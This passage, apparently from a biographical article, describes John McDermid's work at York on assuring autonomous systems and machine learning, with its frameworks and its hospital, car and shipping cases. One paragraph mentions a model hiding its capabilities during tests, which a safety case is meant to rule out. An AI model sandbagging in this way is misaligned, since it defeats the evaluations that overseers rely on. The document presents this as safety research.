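6. **Government services.** Involve regulators in trials of critical systems, so that formal approval can follow faster.

His proposal on assurance is the one most closely connected with his earlier career. He described the AI industry's usual approach as "build-test-improve" and argued, as he had to the Lords, that developers should design for safety from the start. He also thought government was concentrating on the most advanced models, when most regulators would deal with more conventional AI in robots, vehicles and healthcare. Some of the proposals would benefit his own university. He named York Central as a possible site for a growth zone, praised a doctoral training centre at York, and asked ministers to use existing centres of excellence.

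He was blunter about government's abilities in his December 2025 interview with the University of York. He said the officials he had met were trying to do a good job, but the technology was nearly always "far beyond their skills and experience". He added that they were badly short of resources and that politicians pressed them for simple solutions that did not exist. The House of Lords had collected figures that support him, at least for late 2023. The equality regulator had no AI governance specialists or data scientists, while the medicines regulator had the equivalent of one and a half full-time AI governance specialists and two data scientists, although it planned to recruit more.

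McDermid warned in the interview against carrying ideas too freely from one industry to another, which would be a risk if all regulators had the same rules. Carmakers define the conditions in which a self-driving car may operate, such as particular roads and weather. He thought this idea appealing but said engineers could not apply it directly to ships. However, he believed people who control ships remotely could learn from air traffic control.

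In 2026 McDermid proposed a national institute to support all the major regulators, make their work more consistent and give other countries a single point of contact. His article *Is AI breaking democracy?* was based on his contribution to a panel at York's Festival of Ideas. He argued that AI and social media were making honest public debate harder by reinforcing people's existing opinions and spreading convincing fakes. He also expected AI to bring economic growth, which he thought helps sustain support for democracy.

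McDermid saw regulation as the key to both problems, since it could limit the harm and speed up safe use, including by getting new power stations built sooner. He admitted that these aims can conflict, because a rule that delays a dangerous product may also delay a useful one. He regarded the choice between these aims as ethical and political as well as technical. He did not say how much authority the institute would have when regulators disagreed, or who would pay for it.

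## Leading York's work on autonomous systems and machine learning

In his December 2025 interview with the University of York, McDermid named three step changes in safety engineering over the previous ten years: autonomy, machine learning and the unplanned behaviour of groups of systems.

With older systems, engineers could rely on the people in charge to handle unexpected events. McDermid's example was the rerouting of air traffic over the Atlantic after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when controllers had no plan or precedent to follow. An autonomous system may have nobody who can improvise, so its developers have to show in advance that it can handle situations they may not have imagined.

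Machine learning makes a system harder to inspect. A programmer writes the rules of a conventional program and a colleague can read them, but training a machine-learning model produces a large set of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Structural coverage is also of little use, because many neural networks run the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph can exercise every line of the code.

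Groups of systems, such as swarms of drones, can behave in ways that nobody designed. Two drones might each swerve correctly to avoid a third and hit each other. McDermid pointed out that engineers have to make such groups safe even though they can only partly observe and control them. He also wanted much more research on how people and these systems work together.

### From the AAIP to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy

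In January 2018, McDermid became director of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), a £12 million partnership between the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university. Its work included research, demonstrator projects with industry, training, and a free online "Body of Knowledge" on assuring and regulating robots and autonomous systems (University of York, 2020).

The programme offered research awards of up to £500,000 in 2018, according to the news pages of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. It published its first practical guidance in April 2020 and added a course for working engineers in 2021. One demonstrator project led to a report on the legal barriers to remote-controlled and autonomous ships in British waters. In January 2024 the programme announced a project with NATS on automated decision-making tools for air traffic control.

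The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) succeeded the programme and launched publicly in April 2024. McDermid had become its director that January, when he also took up the Lloyd's Register Foundation Chair of Safety. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes the centre as a £10 million partnership, but lists the grant as £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. The partnership figures for the programme and the centre add up to £22 million, and the Foundation does not explain why the grant figure is lower.

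McDermid is also co-director of York's Institute for Safe Autonomy. The university listed him in both posts in June 2026. In 2019 it announced a £35 million research facility for safe autonomy, with specialist laboratories and testing space.

McDermid has said that, as director, he spends much of his time outside the university, working on policy and looking for partners and large grants. He named the carmaker JLR and DNV, a company that certifies ships and other industrial equipment, among the organisations that work with the centre. Within the centre, he helps researchers become independent or get permanent posts, and tries to make sure the group is asking the right questions. He acknowledged that the best ideas often come from the people "immersed in the details". Ibrahim Habli is the centre's research director, and the author lists of its main publications show how much of the work he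 and other colleagues did.

### AMLAS and the pedestrian crossing

The group's guidance on machine learning, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), divided the work into six stages and supplied a reusable piece of safety argument, drawn in GSN, for each. Its six authors all belonged to the AAIP, but McDermid was not an author of either this guidance or the 2025 journal version. The university's 2026 reference to "the frameworks he has developed" therefore gives him too much credit for AMLAS.

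One of the guidance's examples is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Engineers at Bosch and York had worked through it in more detail a year earlier, with AAIP funding. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) applied an earlier version of the guidance's process to a real set of images.

Stage 1, scoping, sets out what the component must do for the whole car to be safe. Gauerhof and colleagues required the detector to identify anyone on or close to the crossing when the car was 50 metres away, place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position, and miss them in no more than one video frame in five. They chose 50 metres as the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. They assumed that comfortable braking slows the car by 20 km/h each second, which gives a braking distance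 of 25 metres. The remaining 25 metres give the car about a second and a half to react at 60 km/h.

Stage 2 turns this into something engineers can measure in an image. The detector draws a box around each person it finds. In an example rule from Hawkins and colleagues, no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The box around someone 100 pixels tall could therefore be up to 110 pixels tall.

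In stage 3, engineers decide what the training and test images must contain. The images have to be relevant to the place where the car will drive, complete enough to cover the conditions there, accurately labelled, and balanced, so that no important group is scarce. The car in the example was to drive in Britain, in daylight and in varied weather. Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public collection of driving videos against these requirements and found that:

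- the videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, and had no British pelican crossings;
- there was no fog and nobody was running;
- people with disabilities were missing, as were people of different skin colours;
- most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

The camera's resolution and position were acceptable. The authors concluded that the collection was not good enough for a safety case but was useful for exploring what the requirements should be.

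Stage 4 covers training. Developers record why they chose a particular kind of model, then test the candidates on images set aside for testing. The crossing detector had an average miss rate of 29% for people more than 50 pixels tall. The rate was 47% for people between 50 and 75 pixels tall and 8% for those between 100 and 200. These averages cover a range of false-alarm rates, so they are not a direct test of the limit of one frame in five. They are still concerning, because distant people look small and the car has to detect them early.

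The crossing study stopped at training. In stage 5, verification, a separate team tests the finished model on images that its developers have never used, including deliberately difficult ones. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a stop-sign detector. Engineers gradually add artificial fog to the images until accuracy falls below the required level. In the paper's made-up graph, this happens at a fog level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If fog on the car's roads should never be that thick, the result supports the claim that the detector can cope with fog there. Mathematical proof can sometimes show that small changes to an image will not change the model's answer, but the methods cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

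Stage 6 is deployment. The car's computer may store the model's numbers less precisely than the computer that trained it, so engineers repeat the tests on the car's hardware. They also monitor the model in use and plan what the car will do if the model's performance drops.

The resulting argument starts from the claim that the detector meets its safety requirements in the environment where the car will drive. Claims about the requirements, the data, the training, the tests and the deployment support it, each with its own evidence. For the crossing detector, the claim that the data are complete would fail because they include no foggy images. To fix the argument, the team would have to collect or create such images, or forbid the car to drive itself in fog.

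### SACE and PRAISE

AMLAS assumes that someone has already worked out the right safety requirements for the component. A second set of guidance, on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers that earlier work. According to dblp, its authors in 2022 were Richard Hawkins, Matt Osborne, Mike Parsons, Mark Nicholson, McDermid and Habli.

SACE deals with the whole system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method. Engineers define where and how the system will operate, identify hazardous situations there, and set requirements and limits to control them. They then make a separate argument about what happens outside those conditions. If the car at the crossing is not allowed to drive itself in snow, it has to recognise snow and either stop safely or hand over to a driver who is ready.

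Changing the wider system can also reduce how much depends on the machine-learning component. For example, a model that steadies a drone might occasionally output a command for a violent turn. A simple monitor between the model and the propellers can block any command above a set limit, so engineers no longer have to show that the model will never produce one.

The environment includes people and their habits. A study of intravenous drugs in intensive care found that nurses sometimes gave a drug before a doctor had written the prescription, against official procedure. In an emergency this could be right. An automated system that required an electronic prescription would prevent the kind of improvisation that McDermid described in air traffic control.

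In 2024 Zoë Porter, Habli, McDermid and Marten Kaas published principles-based ethics assurance (PRAISE), the group's method for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable. It starts from four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The main claim is about justice, and requires a fair distribution of the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's freedom. A system can be safe on average and still be unfair, so developers also have to rule out arrangements in which some people bear risk and get no benefit.

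If the crossing detector missed people in wheelchairs more often because its training images included none, its average score might hardly change. Under PRAISE, the developers would have to consider that group separately and justify any extra risk to it.

Turning such principles into engineering requirements is harder. Habli and colleagues admit that few practical methods exist. They suggest one that Habli and Colin Paterson, two of the seven authors, had helped to develop, and illustrate it with a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has to watch its user to work safely, but the user has a right to privacy. Under this method, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and others write rules for such cases, and software checks the rules for conflicts.

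### BIG and INSYTE

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* came out in March 2025. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and McDermid is listed last among its seven authors. The paper combines the group's methods into one safety case, with PRAISE at the top, SACE below it for each system, and AMLAS below that for each model built for a particular purpose. In the University of York's announcement, *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, McDermid called it "an important step in the integration and consolidation" of this work.

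BIG also covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. For each dangerous capability, developers would have to argue either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that particular controls reduce the risk enough. This part was adapted from work outside York, and the paper noted that such arguments had not yet had independent scrutiny.

McDermid, Yan Jia and Habli had already distinguished "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model can do, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a particular use of it. Habli and colleagues think that safety must be judged separately for each use, in line with McDermid's evidence to the Lords. However, they make an exception for behaviour that would be worrying in any use, such as a model hiding what it can do during tests, and want developers to show with high confidence that it does not happen.

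BIG is still mostly a design. Its examples come from different systems, including the dressing robot, a drone and a satellite, and none covers the whole argument. The paper describes case studies on real systems as an urgent need. BIG also doesn't fully address McDermid's concern about groups of systems. Engineers can include a separate argument for each system, but showing that two drones are each safe does not show that they are safe together.

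INSYTE is a way of describing AI systems so that engineers, regulators and others can discuss them in the same terms. Porter, Calinescu, Lim and 13 others, including McDermid, argued in *INSYTE* (2025) that existing classifications had fallen behind, particularly for agentic AI, which uses general-purpose models to pursue broad goals that take many steps.

INSYTE rates a system on eight dimensions: how incompletely its task is specified, how much it adapts, the breadth and depth of what it can do, how varied its surroundings are, how fast they change, and how far it operates without human intervention and without human oversight. It plots the scores on a diagram shaped like a spider's web. A warehouse robot and an office assistant might both work for hours without help, so a single scale of autonomy could place them at the same level. On INSYTE, the assistant would probably score much higher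 for breadth and for an incompletely specified task. The diagram can help engineers see which questions a safety case will have to address, though it does not show whether either system is safe.

Some of York's recent work on these questions was done without McDermid. For example, Shaun Feakins, Habli and Phillip Morgan wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, about safety cases for the most advanced models.

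### Use in hospitals, cars and ships

The clearest measured result comes from healthcare, where McDermid and four colleagues published the original study in 2021. The team worked on a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatment includes a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and a sudden change in its dose can be dangerous. Across 2,160 recorded decisions, the model recommended a large change in dose 35% of the time, while doctors had made one in 3% of the same cases.

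The researchers added a penalty to the training, equal to λ × max(|change| − 0.75, 0), where the change is in micrograms per kilogram per minute and λ sets the penalty's severity. A change of 1.25 therefore adds a penalty of 0.5λ, and a change of 0.5 adds none. They also gave the model information about the relative change in dose. Large changes fell to 8%, which is a big improvement in one hazard but still more than twice the doctors' rate. Results from old records do not show that patients would do better.

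Festor and colleagues later applied AMLAS to a similar sepsis system, the AI Clinician. Paterson and colleagues report that the hardest work came in the first two stages, where doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. In another case, users of a prostate cancer diagnosis tool already in clinical use found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to revisit the stage 1 hazard analysis, which had missed this hazard.

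The University of York's own account, *Seeking safety in autonomous systems*, also says that a project led by NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body in England, found AMLAS closely aligned with clinical practice. It quotes praise from Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch, who is not an independent source because she was lead author of the crossing study with the York team.

Better independent evidence comes from cars. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues described a pedestrian emergency braking system they built in Sweden. They believed they were the first outside York to apply AMLAS in full. They produced the 34 kinds of document and evidence AMLAS calls for, and published the software and the safety case. They judged the evidence sufficient for the machine-learning component.

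The safety case was large, even though the system ran only in a simulator and under very restricted conditions. Borg and colleagues also found that simulated images were particularly limited as examples of non-pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody put in it, so it lacks many of the shapes on a real street that a detector might mistake for a person. They warned that the formula for choosing the final model hides important decisions, such as how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer missed people, and that the whole team needs to agree on the formula.

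The published evidence from shipping is weaker. IChemE's conference biography, *Professor John A McDermid OBE FREng*, lists maritime transport among the sectors that use the centre's frameworks. In November 2024 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy announced a report that found increased confidence in the safety assurance of autonomous processes across the industry. Greater confidence may help companies adopt the technology, but it does not show that ships are safer.

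### Rare situations

A team can follow every stage of AMLAS and still have little evidence about rare events. If a dangerous situation appears in one image in a million, a random test set of 100,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. The detector could then pass every test without processing an image of that situation.

Deliberately collecting difficult images helps, but the combinations of conditions multiply quickly. The stop-sign example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, damage to the sign and obstruction. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Three more features with four levels each would raise the total to 110,592, and the list would still leave out anything nobody had thought to include. Paterson and colleagues accept that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems.

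The York group supplements testing with other measures. Engineers can restrict where the system operates, add monitors and simpler backups, and write a separate argument for why they believe they have found all the hazards. They also keep checking the system after it enters service and revise the safety case when they learn something new, as the prostate cancer team had to.

These measures reduce the risk from rare situations, but some failures are hard to monitor. A monitor can easily detect that a drone is turning too sharply, but it is much harder to detect that a camera has missed a pedestrian, because the car has no list of the people who are there. A second sensor might detect the person, unless the same fog or glare affects both. Paterson and colleagues list reliable monitoring among the problems they have not solved, along with setting precise safety targets for a model and justifying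 the choice of data.
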